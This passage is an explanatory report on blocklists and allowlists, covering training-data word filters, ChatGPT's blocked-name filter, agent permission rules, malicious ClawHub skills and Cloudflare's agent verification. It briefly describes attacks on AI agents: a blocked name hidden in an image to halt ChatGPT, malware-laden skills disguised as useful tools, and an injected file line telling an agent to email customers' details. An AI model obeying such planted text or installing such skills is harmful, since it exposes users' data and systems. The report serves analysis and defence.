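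Cryptographic proofs can replace some of that trust. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three additions to systems like Apple's and describes them as practical and efficient.

The first proves that outside groups have approved the list. In outline, each group digitally signs the hashes it has approved, and a user's device checks these signatures against the encrypted list it receives. The hashes stay hidden from the device, but the company can't add one that lacks the required approvals. A phone could then check Apple's promise about two jurisdictions. Users would still have to trust the groups, which could approve an entry without looking at the picture carefully, and very few organisations can lawfully examine the pictures.

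The second proves that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, without revealing what is. A newspaper worried about a famous protest photograph could get a definite answer about it. However, somebody has to think of the picture first, and the answer doesn't cover another photograph taken a second later from a different angle. The company also can't provide proofs for whatever files people submit, because an offender could then find out which pictures are safe to share.

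Under the third guarantee, users eventually find out if the system wrongly matched their photographs and revealed them to the company. They might otherwise never know that a stranger had looked at their pictures, though the notice would come too late to prevent it. The guarantee also covers only match errors, if a false positive means that the user's photograph is not the one on the list. A user with a picture that should never have been listed would be correctly matched and have no right to a notice.

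Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't settle whether to trust the list or the company's software. In their survey, Scheffler and Mayer do not endorse any system that discloses the contents of encrypted messages, because they think none yet offers enough assurance. The code for the proofs, CITP's *public-verification* (2021), was written for Apple's system and last updated in December 2022, the month Apple dropped the plan.

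The idea could still be useful elsewhere. British law now includes a power to require scanning of encrypted messages, and companies already match hashes on services that aren't encrypted. Later designs add a permanent record of every change, so an auditor can see when an entry was added and who supplied it. That would make a hasty addition easier to trace, but approval by outsiders still depends on their judgement, and in December 2008 the IWF would have signed in good faith a list that included the Wikipedia page.

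## Word and name lists that filter language models

When an internet provider removes a wrong entry from its blocklist, customers can reach the site again almost at once. The effects of a list used to choose a language model's training data are much harder to undo. The developer applies the list before training the model, so its effects stay in the model even if the developer later discards the list.

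A language model learns by predicting the next word across a huge collection of text. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve those predictions. If D is the collection of pages and L is a list of banned words, then:

weights = train(pages in D that contain no word in L)

Editing L after training does not change the model's weights. Police can correct a hot list without changing the model that reads number plates, but a list of banned words has already affected what the language model learned.

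### From search suggestions to training data

The word list best known for filtering language models is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, published by Shutterstock, a stock photography company. Shutterstock used it to keep words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. It chose entries by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company admitted that the answer was subjective and invited anyone to add words. The list has versions in more than two dozen languages.

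Researchers at Google then used the English version to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from an April 2019 copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To remove offensive language, they dropped every page that contained any listed word. Google used C4 to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, which were among the largest English language models of their time.

If Shutterstock's search box doesn't suggest "sex", the user can still type it, so a mistake there does little harm. In C4, the same entry deletes a whole page about sex education or sex discrimination law. "Sex" is a reasonable word for a photo library not to suggest, so this isn't a list error. The harm came from reusing the list with a far harsher rule, much as planners in the Iran war chose targets using function codes meant for analysts.

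### What the C4 filter removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the word list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but those pages held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 21%. On average, the removed pages were more than three times as long as the pages that stayed.

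A filter that removes any page containing a listed word tends to remove long pages more often than short ones. If each word on a page has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the list, a 400-word page has a 96% chance of passing the filter, and a 5,000-word page has a 61% chance. Words on real pages are less random than this, but a long report is still much more likely to contain a listed word than a short product description.

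The researchers took a random 100,000 of the removed pages and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The remaining 69% of the pages may still include harmful ones, since the list also targets slurs and the software sorted pages by topic.

The researchers also searched for 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "bisexual", were most strongly associated with removal. In a sample of 50 removed pages, the researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual, including pages about same-sex marriage. Most of this small sample, though, was the sort of material Google wanted to remove.

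The largest differences were between dialects. A statistical model estimated the most likely dialect of each page. Other researchers had trained the model on 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Estimated dialect | Share of pages the list removed | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
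| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

The estimates describe a page's dialect, not who wrote it, and they come from a model trained on tweets, which may be less reliable on other kinds of writing. The last column also shows that the word list was not the main reason C4 had so little African American English. The removal rates imply that even without the list, its share would have been roughly 0.11%, or about one page in 900.

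Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to build web corpora, and expected models trained on such data to do badly on text by and about minorities. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with and without the list. T5 is long out of date, so their figures are now mainly a record of how one influential corpus was built.

### Blocking web domains

Many builders of open corpora have since turned to lists of web addresses, especially one from the University of Toulouse that schools use to control which sites pupils can visit. The list has separate sections for subjects such as pornography, gambling and phishing. Its curator, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week.

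Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, checked how well the "adult" section worked on OSCAR, a large open corpus. It flagged 32,870 of 52 million French pages. The team read the first 100 and found that 23 were not sexually explicit, including two from LGBTQI+ websites. A separate search found 1,063 flagged pages from the site of *Têtu*, a French gay magazine, about 3% of all flagged pages.

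Most of the wrongly flagged pages came from sites that should not have been on the list. The researchers suspected that the addresses had once belonged to adult sites, which would mean the list was out of date. The 23% is only a rough estimate, because the first 100 pages are not a random sample. The list also seemed to miss a lot, since an earlier audit had found a higher proportion of adult material in a previous version of OSCAR than the list flagged in the new one.

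OSCAR's builders labelled the flagged pages instead of deleting them, so anyone who distrusts the label can keep the pages, and a developer can apply a corrected list later without collecting the text again.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a more useful check of the same list. The team wanted to avoid both word lists, which had removed legal and medical pages, and learned classifiers, which can remove too much text from minorities. They checked 832 million pages against about 4.6 million entries from the Toulouse list, and 6 million pages matched. They then reviewed every address with more than 4,000 matches and took harmless ones off the list, such as blogging platforms and pop culture news sites.

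The check found fewer than 100 wrongly listed domains among the list's 4.6 million entries, but they accounted for a significant part of everything the list had filtered out. Counting the pages each entry removed gave a much better idea of the damage than the error rate, which would be only about 0.002% for 100 bad entries. The check did not cover smaller sites, so a wrongly listed site with 50 pages probably stayed on the list.

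RefinedWeb's builders also blocked Wikipedia, GitHub and other well-regarded sites, so that people could combine their corpus with existing collections without duplicating text. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) blocks Wikipedia for a similar reason. A developer who reused either list to filter out harmful sites would remove Wikipedia by mistake, unless the list gave a reason for each entry.

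The Japanese team began with the Toulouse list and added sites where the proportion of pages with unwanted expressions passed a threshold. They set the thresholds by hand to catch as many harmful sites as possible, and acknowledged that the list therefore included many harmless ones, whose owners had no say in this tradeoff.

These methods are still in use. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes filtering RedPajama, an existing web corpus, with tags based on the Toulouse list. It also describes using C4's rules, including the removal of pages with toxic words, four years after Dodge and colleagues advised against such removal. Tags also preserve the list as it stood at the time of tagging. If Prigent has since removed a wrong entry, a corpus that relies on the old tags still leaves the site out.

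The word lists also have maintenance problems. According to *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor to Shutterstock's list, nobody maintains the original any more. The successor combines many lists from around the web into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and its description includes a request for native speakers to review them. Until they have done so, a developer who filters with it relies on the judgement of many unknown curators, some of whom have abandoned their lists.

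### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for the names of two law professors, and people soon found more names.

| Name | Who he is | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery |
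| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Complained about an invented sexual harassment allegation |
| Guido Scorza | Board member of Italy's data protection authority | Wrote about using European privacy law to have his data deleted |
| David Mayer | Not clear which one | A mistake by one of OpenAI's tools, according to the company |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | Unknown |
| David Faber | CNBC presenter | Unknown |

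The model itself could write the names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) found that they caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models, or on its test site for developers. In ChatGPT the names caused an error in any context, but adding a middle initial avoided it. This behaviour fits a separate program that searches the model's output for exact strings of letters and cuts it off when it finds one. A model that had learned to avoid a person would probably have declined in its own words and recognised the name with or without the initial.

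Asking ChatGPT for the reason was little help. Readers who commented on *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024) posted answers in which it mentioned privacy, defamation and a lack of reliable information. These explanations were plausible, but nothing suggests the model had access to the filter.

Hood's case probably started the list. He had exposed bribery, but ChatGPT said he had been convicted of taking part in it. Ars Technica reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and that ChatGPT was failing on his name by the middle of that year. The block stopped the false statements, but it also kept ChatGPT from telling anyone that Hood was the whistleblower.

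The reasons for the other entries are less certain than that article's title implies. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objects that much of the explanation is speculation, which is true for Zittrain and Faber. Zittrain had not threatened to sue or asked for a block. Suing did not guarantee a block either, since Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023 and ChatGPT still wrote his name. OpenAI never published its criteria, so outsiders can't tell which of these entries were list errors.

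Mayer is the exception, because OpenAI admitted to The Guardian that a tool had "mistakenly flagged this name". Mind Matters quotes a TechCrunch report that identifies it as one of the company's internal privacy tools. One popular theory traced the flag to David Mayer, a theatre historian whom security watchlists had confused with a Chechen militant who used the same name. There is no direct evidence for this theory, but if it is right, a match error on one list led to an entry on another.

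A list of names also produces false matches for everyone else who has a listed name. Hundreds or thousands of people are probably called David Mayer, and a teacher with a David Mayer in the class couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort the register. TransUnion's terrorist alerts also flagged people who only shared a name with someone on a list.

Outsiders could exploit the filter too. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website owner could have put a blocked name on a page to keep ChatGPT from summarising it.

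### Editing a list and retraining a model

OpenAI had unblocked "David Mayer" by 3 December, about a week after the first Reddit post about the block. Deleting an entry like this should take minutes and doesn't require changing the model. The same is true of deleting an entry from a list of tools that an AI agent may use.

In April 2025, two years after Turley complained about the false allegation, ChatGPT was still refusing to discuss him, according to tests by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group. Turley wrote that OpenAI had never contacted him. The obstacle can't have been technical, since the company had already shown with Mayer that it could remove a name quickly.

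OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* now sets out a procedure for people who want ChatGPT to stop giving information about them. They must supply links to the chats, proof of identity and their reasons. OpenAI weighs their privacy against the public interest, but says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". Stated criteria are an improvement on an unexplained list, but the procedure includes no way to ask for a blocked name to be restored. Turley asks whether people should have a "positive right to be known", and notes that American law has no established precedent for one.

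A runtime filter also doesn't change the model. In 2024, an application using the API could still have repeated a false story about Turley if the model still produced it. The Decoder similarly criticizes OpenAI's removal form, saying it may limit the damage but won't stop ChatGPT from inventing things about people.

A mistake in a training filter is much more expensive to correct. A filter bug left some test questions in the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and the company discovered it only after training had finished. Dodge and colleagues recount that retraining would have cost too much, so OpenAI kept the model and estimated how far the bug had affected its test scores.

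A developer who regrets using a word list can continue training the model on the pages the list removed, or wait to make the correction in the next model. Continuing costs less than starting again, but the developer must have kept the pages, and the result may differ from a model trained on them from the start. Dodge and colleagues made the pages removed from C4 easier to recover by publishing the version without the word filter.

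Wrong entries in a training filter are also less likely to be noticed. A user who types "Brian Hood" gets an error and can complain. If a filter removes training text about same-sex marriage law, the model may answer questions on the subject slightly less well, but no error appears, and even an expert would struggle to trace the gap to a word list.

### Simple lists or learned classifiers?

The alternative to a list is usually a classifier, a model that learns from examples which text to remove. Unlike a word list, it can take context into account. Dodge and colleagues point out that people can be hateful without using any listed word, and that a slur can mean something different when members of the group it targets use it among themselves. A good classifier could keep a medical page and remove a pornographic one that uses the same vocabulary. Abadji and colleagues thought classifiers were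 the natural next step for OSCAR.

Simple lists still have advantages. They take little enough computation to run on billions of pages, and they give the same result every time. Anyone can read them, which is why outsiders could work out what C4's filter had removed and why RefinedWeb's builders could correct much of the damage by deleting fewer than 100 domains from their blocklist. If a classifier wrongly removes pages about gay people, its developer has no entry to delete and has to find better examples, retrain it and check that the new version hasn't made other mistakes.

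Much of the harm in C4 also came from the rule for applying its word list, rather than from using a list at all. RefinedWeb used a word list too, but only on web addresses. One word such as "porn" was enough to block an address, while milder words such as "webcam" blocked it only if two of them appeared. The list also left out fragments like "ass", which would have blocked any address containing "Massachusetts". A similar rule for page text, with a higher limit for longer pages, would probably have saved many of the medical and legal documents that C4 lost.

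For training data, a sensible compromise is to use a list to flag doubtful pages and a classifier to select which of them to remove, with people checking a sample. Allen and Hatfield proposed a similar cascade for sanctions screening, and this one has the same weakness, since harmful pages that the list misses never reach the classifier.

Names are poor entries for a simple list because the name itself is hardly ever the problem. OpenAI had agreed to filter out false statements about Hood, but it blocked his name instead. A classifier trained to detect the false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery could have blocked that claim and still let ChatGPT describe what he actually did. It would have missed some rewordings, and in 2023 running a second model on every answer might have seemed excessive for one Australian mayor. A simple text search for his name could have reduced the computation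 by sending only the answers that mentioned him to the classifier.

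## Lists of permitted sites, commands and tools for AI agents

ChatGPT's name filter could only stop an answer, but lists for AI agents determine which websites they may open, which commands they may run and which tools they may install. The agent's developer, the company that deploys it, the user who clicks "yes" and strangers who publish tools in public registries all write these lists. Websites have also begun to list the agents they will admit.

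### Who writes an agent's lists

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has very little internet access by default. According to OpenAI, the cloud version can download the software a project needs during a setup phase, and the agent then works offline unless the customer turns on internet access. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that customers who do so can restrict the agent to an allowlist of web domains. They can write the list from scratch or start from a preset called "common dependencies". According to *Codex CLI Network Security* (Vaughan, 2026), the preset contains more than 70 sites, mostly places where programmers download code. A customer who picks it relies on OpenAI's judgement of every site, probably without reading the list.

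OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's policy for its own use of Codex. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to predict what every project will need, but someone has to answer the approval requests.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the same idea to commands and tools as well as domains. Allow rules let it act without the user's approval, ask rules require approval, and deny rules block the action. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Claude Code also runs a built-in set of read-only commands without a prompt. Users can't edit this set, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command in it.

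The Claude Code software, rather than the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in the prompt doesn't change what the agent is allowed to do. But the software compares the rules with the text of a command, and Anthropic warns that a rule may not match if the same program is started in a different way. For limits that must hold, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, a closed-off environment that the computer's operating system enforces.

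Claude Code doesn't resolve conflicts between allow and deny rules the same way everywhere. According to a guide from the University of Vermont's IT staff, users cannot override a deny rule set by an administrator. In the sandbox's list of readable files, however, allow rules override deny rules, so users can widen their own access. An administrator who assumed both lists worked the same way might believe a folder was blocked when it wasn't. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a setting that fixes this by ignoring any read permissions the administrator didn't write.

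Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, blocks whole categories of site. Two of Anthropic's help pages disagree about financial sites. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that Claude can't open adult sites or known piracy sites and asks before opening financial ones, but *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* includes banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories blocked by default. One of the pages is presumably out of date, and a user whose bank won't load can't tell which. Anthropic says it has probably missed some sites in the blocked categories and asks users to report them. The request doesn't mention sites blocked by mistake, like the French magazine that the Toulouse list classed as adult.

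Companies can add their own lists to Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and expanding it over time. Administrators will have little need to look for sites to add, because employees will ask for the ones they need, but nobody has the same reason to ask for a site to be removed.

### Booking a flight

In *The age of agents*, Lee describes a user who asks an agent to find the best deal on a return flight to New York. Suppose an employee gives this task to a hypothetical agent that combines features of the products above and can install extra tools, called skills, from a public registry. Five lists affect the trip.

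| List | Who writes it | If an entry is missing | If an entry is stale | If an entry is too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills it may install | Outside publishers and the registry | No skill covers a small airline | A skill has changed since the registry approved it | The agent can install anything, including a fake fare finder |
| Commands it may run without asking | Developer, employer and user | The agent stops to ask before saving the itinerary | A permission from last year's trip still applies | Permission for one calendar script covers others |
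| Sites it may visit | Employer | The cheapest airline is left out of the search | A travel agency has closed and a stranger owns its address | The agent can read pages that anyone may write |
| Categories of site it may not visit | Developer | The agent opens a site it should avoid | A hotel can't be reached because its address once belonged to a piracy site | The agent can't compare travel insurance |
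| Agents the airline admits | The airline or its supplier | The airline turns the agent away | The airline admits an agent that has started to misbehave | Admitting one agent admits everyone who uses it |

A missing airline can go unnoticed, which weakens the usual argument for allowlists, that people spot omissions. An agent that can't open one airline's site may try another and report a fare of £540, and the employee never learns that the unlisted airline was charging £410. Because the agent finished the task, the employee has no obvious reason to complain.

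A setting determines how visible the omission is. When a command in Claude Code's sandbox tries to reach a new domain, the software normally prompts the user for approval, but an administrator can have it block unlisted domains automatically. Automatic blocking protects against careless approval but also makes anyone less likely to reconsider the list.

What an allowlist permits also depends on exactly how its rules match addresses. In Claude Code, a rule that allows web pages from example.com doesn't cover book.example.com. An employer who listed only an airline's main address could let the agent read about flights but not reach the booking page. A wildcard that covers every subdomain would fix this, and would be fairly safe for a site that the airline controls, but less so for a large platform where anyone can publish. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains can create a route for data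 to leak. An allowlist entry shows only that somebody approved the destination, not that everything there is harmless.

With Claude in Chrome, the employee would have to make the ticket purchase themselves. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits Claude from making purchases, whatever permissions the user has granted. It also requires explicit permission before Claude enters potentially sensitive information, which would presumably include a passport number. The ban on purchases is blunt, but paying takes the employee a minute, and a wrong ticket may not be refundable.

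### Harmful skills on ClawHub

The list of available skills is the hardest of the five for an employer to check, because outsiders write the skills. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a job. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, gets many of its skills from a public registry called ClawHub.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 harmful skills on ClawHub and the code-sharing site GitHub within a week in early 2026. The skills were disguised as useful tools, such as automated cryptocurrency traders. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that one account had published more than 300 skills under names like "Yahoo Finance", and that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning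 service, found malware in all of them. The number of harmful skills can therefore be much larger than the number of people publishing them.

| Source of the count | Skills examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Research, early audit | 2,857 | 341 malicious, later raised to 824 as ClawHub grew |
| Analysis reported in February 2026 | 3,984 | 283 exposed passwords or other credentials |
| OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious |

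The February figure comes from The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) and concerns security flaws, which can result from carelessness. The other two rows come from Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*. Koi first classed 12% of the skills it examined as malicious, compared with 0.3% in the May count. The registry had removed many harmful skills by then, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the May verdicts came from the registry's own automated review and nobody had checked them all by hand. Koc and colleagues decline to treat their data as an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

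The first harmful skills caused trouble because users treated the registry, which was only a catalogue, as an allowlist. The skills may not have been list errors, since a registry that publishes whatever people submit has hardly any criteria for an entry to fail.

ClawHub responded by adding criteria. According to The Decoder, software now scans every published skill under a partnership with VirusTotal, approving those that look harmless, putting a warning label on suspicious ones and blocking malicious ones. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says ClawHub has since removed the skills from the early attacks or marked them as malicious.

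The removals were incomplete, at least for a time. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* found that a public GitHub copy of the registry still contained skills that the OpenClaw team had deleted from the main database. The police copy of the FBI's terrorist watchlist had a similar fault.

Scanning also proved difficult. By May, ClawHub was using three scanners, and Koc and colleagues found that they seldom agreed. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82% were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.7% of the total.

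Much of the disagreement comes from the scanners looking for different things. VirusTotal checks the files in a skill for known malware, and it flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious. SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner, examines a skill's instructions and how much access it asks for. It flagged only 14 of those 206, but 75% of the suspicious ones. A registry that relied on either scanner alone would miss most of what the other found.

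ClawHub uses a language model, usually GPT-5.5, to weigh the scanners' results and make the final decision, so an AI model helps decide what other AI agents may install. Koc and colleagues warn that the model's verdicts are not ground truth and are partly circular, since SkillSpector also uses a language model. OpenClaw and NVIDIA employees wrote the study, so they were assessing their own registry and one of their own scanners, though neither performed well.

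The suspicious category contains 38% of the skills in the study. If each of them carries a warning label, users who install a few skills will see the label often, usually with no visible harm afterwards, and may stop reading it.

Approval also applies only to the version that somebody examined. Koc and colleagues cite research on Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, which has its own catalogue of skills. The research found that developers could change how a skill worked behind the scenes after Amazon had approved it. For the flight-booking agent, this would be a form of list drift in which the name on the registry stays the same but the skill behind it does something else.

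### Users who approve almost everything

When no list determines whether an agent may take an action, the software often asks the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

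That number alone doesn't prove much, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful person would approve nearly all of them. A test by Anthropic is better evidence. According to the website Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, an AI model that reviews each action in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as the session went on.

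In August 2026 Anthropic made this classifier the default reviewer for most individual and team subscribers, while large enterprise customers still have to choose it. The case for the change looks strong, although Anthropic sells the product and ran the test. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the catch rate doesn't measure how many harmless ones it blocks. Anthropic also says that auto mode users at companies produce about 25% more finished code changes, but this is weaker evidence because early adopters may have been more productive anyway.

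The rules still apply when the classifier is on. An ask rule, for example, still prompts the user, so a company can keep a person involved in the few decisions where it most wants one.

Fatigue does more lasting damage when an approval is saved to an allowlist. Claude Code's prompt for a command offers "Yes", which lets the command run once, and "Yes, and don't ask again", which usually saves a rule for that project. Anthropic says the rule also applies to future sessions. A tired user who chooses the second option has added to an allowlist, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

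Anthropic sensibly limits how Claude Code remembers approvals. Claude Code offers to remember an approval only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. Permission to change files lasts only until the session ends. When a user approves several commands joined together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each one that needs approval, so a later reader can see what the user agreed to.

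Users are much more selective about plans. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that people read plans carefully but click through single prompts by reflex. Part of the difference must be that plans are easier to disagree with, since a user can reject one just for being a poor idea. Still, someone booking a flight would probably do better to check one page with the dates, the airline and the total price than to approve 40 separate clicks.

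### Which agents a website admits

Even if the agent's own lists all allow it to visit the airline's website, the website may block it. Many websites leave part of that decision to Cloudflare, which relays their traffic and keeps a list of "verified" bots and agents.

A bot's operator applies through an online form. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires the bot to identify itself honestly and not to abuse its access, for instance by ignoring a site's published rules for bots. A bot can identify itself with a cryptographic signature on each request, which Cloudflare checks against a key the operator has published. A signature is much harder to forge than a bot's name, which anyone can copy.

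Cloudflare introduced a class of "signed agents" in August 2025 for agents that act for many different users. The first were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, according to Lee. In July 2026 Cloudflare merged signed agents into the verified list, with a label showing whether one operator or many users direct the bot. It also gave all its customers separate controls for search, agent and training bots, according to its *Your site, your rules* (2026). An airline, for example, can now admit agents that book flights while refusing bots that collect text for training.

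Cloudflare publishes its grounds for removing a bot's verified status, including unpatched security flaws and traffic that doesn't fit the bot's stated purpose. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds ongoing behavior checks to Verified Bot status* (2026) reports that Cloudflare removed AI search company Perplexity's bot in 2025 for trying to collect pages from sites that had opted out. In October 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would keep assessing how verified bots behave, publish the scores and let customers set their own thresholds. Continuous checks are a good way to deal with stale entries, which the original approval could not prevent.

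*Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, by Agent Community, describes a cruder method that Cloudflare used earlier to keep its list current. Cloudflare required a minimum volume of traffic, removed agents that became inactive and restored them when their traffic returned. Automatic expiry would have helped the FBI's watchlist, but here it works against small operators, because a good agent with 50 users could have trouble getting on the list and staying there.

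Verifying an agent also doesn't verify the person using it. If one person uses a popular agent to commit fraud and an airline blocks the agent, everyone else who uses that agent is shut out too. Spain's match-day blocks had a similar effect, cutting off every site that shared an address with a pirate site. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a newer control that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent, using a scrambled identifier in place of the user's name.

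### Is Cloudflare becoming a gatekeeper?

Jordi Montes, a programmer, has called Cloudflare's system "an allowlist for the open web". He argues that nobody should have to apply to one company before sending software to a website. He wants agents to carry proof of whom they act for, in a form that any site can check. Ingram, who quotes Montes at length in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, points out that Montes built a payment service for agents and so has an interest in their spread, but thinks the objection deserves attention anyway.

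Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* raises a similar worry about Cloudflare's list of AI bots to block, which the company updates unilaterally. Cloudflare has AI products of its own. In the article's hypothetical example, a new rival to one of Cloudflare's partners ends up on the list, which would be list capture. The one removal described above fits the published criteria, although Cloudflare both made the accusation and ruled on it.

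Cloudflare replies that it doesn't own the system. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni stress that the company builds on open standards that anyone can implement, and that website owners choose which agents to admit. They call Cloudflare "one option, not the whole stack". They also write that it "sits in the middle of all of this by design", which is roughly what the critics object to.

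Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a simple format in which anyone can publish a registry of agents and the addresses of their keys. A website could load one registry from Cloudflare, another from a university and a third of its own. A site owner who distrusted Cloudflare's choices could switch to another curator's registry and still check signatures with the same technology.

This answers the technical part of the objection fairly well, but the practical part less well, because most site owners will probably keep their supplier's default settings. Their freedom to choose otherwise does little for a new agent that those settings block. Rijo reports that Cloudflare is now forming a coalition to take agent identity to the internet's standards bodies, but hasn't named the members. The coalition will be more convincing if it includes Cloudflare's competitors.

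Having many curators is also risky because some will abandon their lists, as the operators of several email blocklists did. People could easily notice those failures because the lists caused everyone's mail to be rejected. If a stranger took over an abandoned registry of trusted agents, the change could be harder to notice, because the stranger could keep the existing agents and add a few more.

People also disagree about whether a website's list should be final. Perplexity and Amazon, for example, dispute whether a user's authorisation is enough for an agent to act on Amazon's site. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, suggests that the user should decide on whose behalf the agent acts and the platform should decide where it may act. On that view, the airline may refuse the employee's agent even though it would have sold the employee the same ticket. But the airline would have a commercial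 reason to accept the agent because, as Galilee and colleagues observe, a site that blocks an agent also blocks the customer who sent it.

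## What an AI agent's specification should say about lists

Software enforces most of the lists that restrict an agent, so the model has little influence over them. It has much more influence when a company gives it a list of names and asks it to refuse payments, withhold bookings or report people. How it treats a doubtful entry then depends partly on its developer's specification. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that little independent guidance exists for writing such documents.

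### Whose instruction is an entry?

Suppose a payments company tells an agent to refuse any transfer to a shop on an attached blocklist. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's (here, the payments company's), then the user's. Text in a file or a tool's output has no authority unless someone higher up delegates it. The blocklist therefore has only the authority the company's instruction gives it. If the file also contained a line telling the agent to email customers' details to a stranger, the agent should ignore that line.

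According to Mowshowitz's comparison of the old and new texts, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), this order is fundamentally unchanged in the current version. Anthropic's rules lead to a similar result. Claude takes instructions from its "principals", whom Anthropic defines as itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to treat documents and search results as information, not orders, and generally to follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it.

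Both schemes deal well with stray commands in a file, but less well with the names on the list. The payments company approved its instruction once. If a curator adds 500 shops the following week, each new entry has the company's authority even though nobody at the company has looked at it. A specification could limit the delegation to entries that meet the list's stated criteria.

Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model may also set aside an instruction "suspected to be mistaken" and should typically ignore instructions that don't apply. Read literally, that would let an agent with doubts about an entry make the payment without telling anyone. The current version is more suitable. By Mowshowitz's account, the model should check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. It should flag disagreement, but not treat its guess about what someone would decide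 as their actual decision. It also may not get round a restriction by passing the job to someone else, such as another agent.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an earlier revision, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false premises. An out-of-date list entry is a false premise, but it is easier to miss in a database field than in a question.

Entries that have gone out of date still fit poorly into OpenAI's new list of risks, which Mowshowitz gives as manipulation by third parties, failures by the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Suppose the blocklist includes a web address that fraudsters once used to sell goods they never sent. The fraudsters let the registration lapse, and a bakery now owns the address. If the agent refuses a payment to the bakery, nobody has manipulated it, it has read the entry correctly, and the company's instruction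 was sensible.

### Law, outsiders and illegitimate power

OpenAI's highest-ranking rules, which it calls root-level, require models to avoid breaking the law. That is enough guidance for an agent applying an American sanctions list at an American bank, but less helpful for one at a bank like Italy's Banca Etica, which acted on an American designation that did not legally bind it.

Under the 2025 text, the model should default to inaction when two root-level rules conflict. That is the cautious choice for a list of military targets, but for a blocklist it usually means refusing the payment, which resolves the conflict against the listed person.

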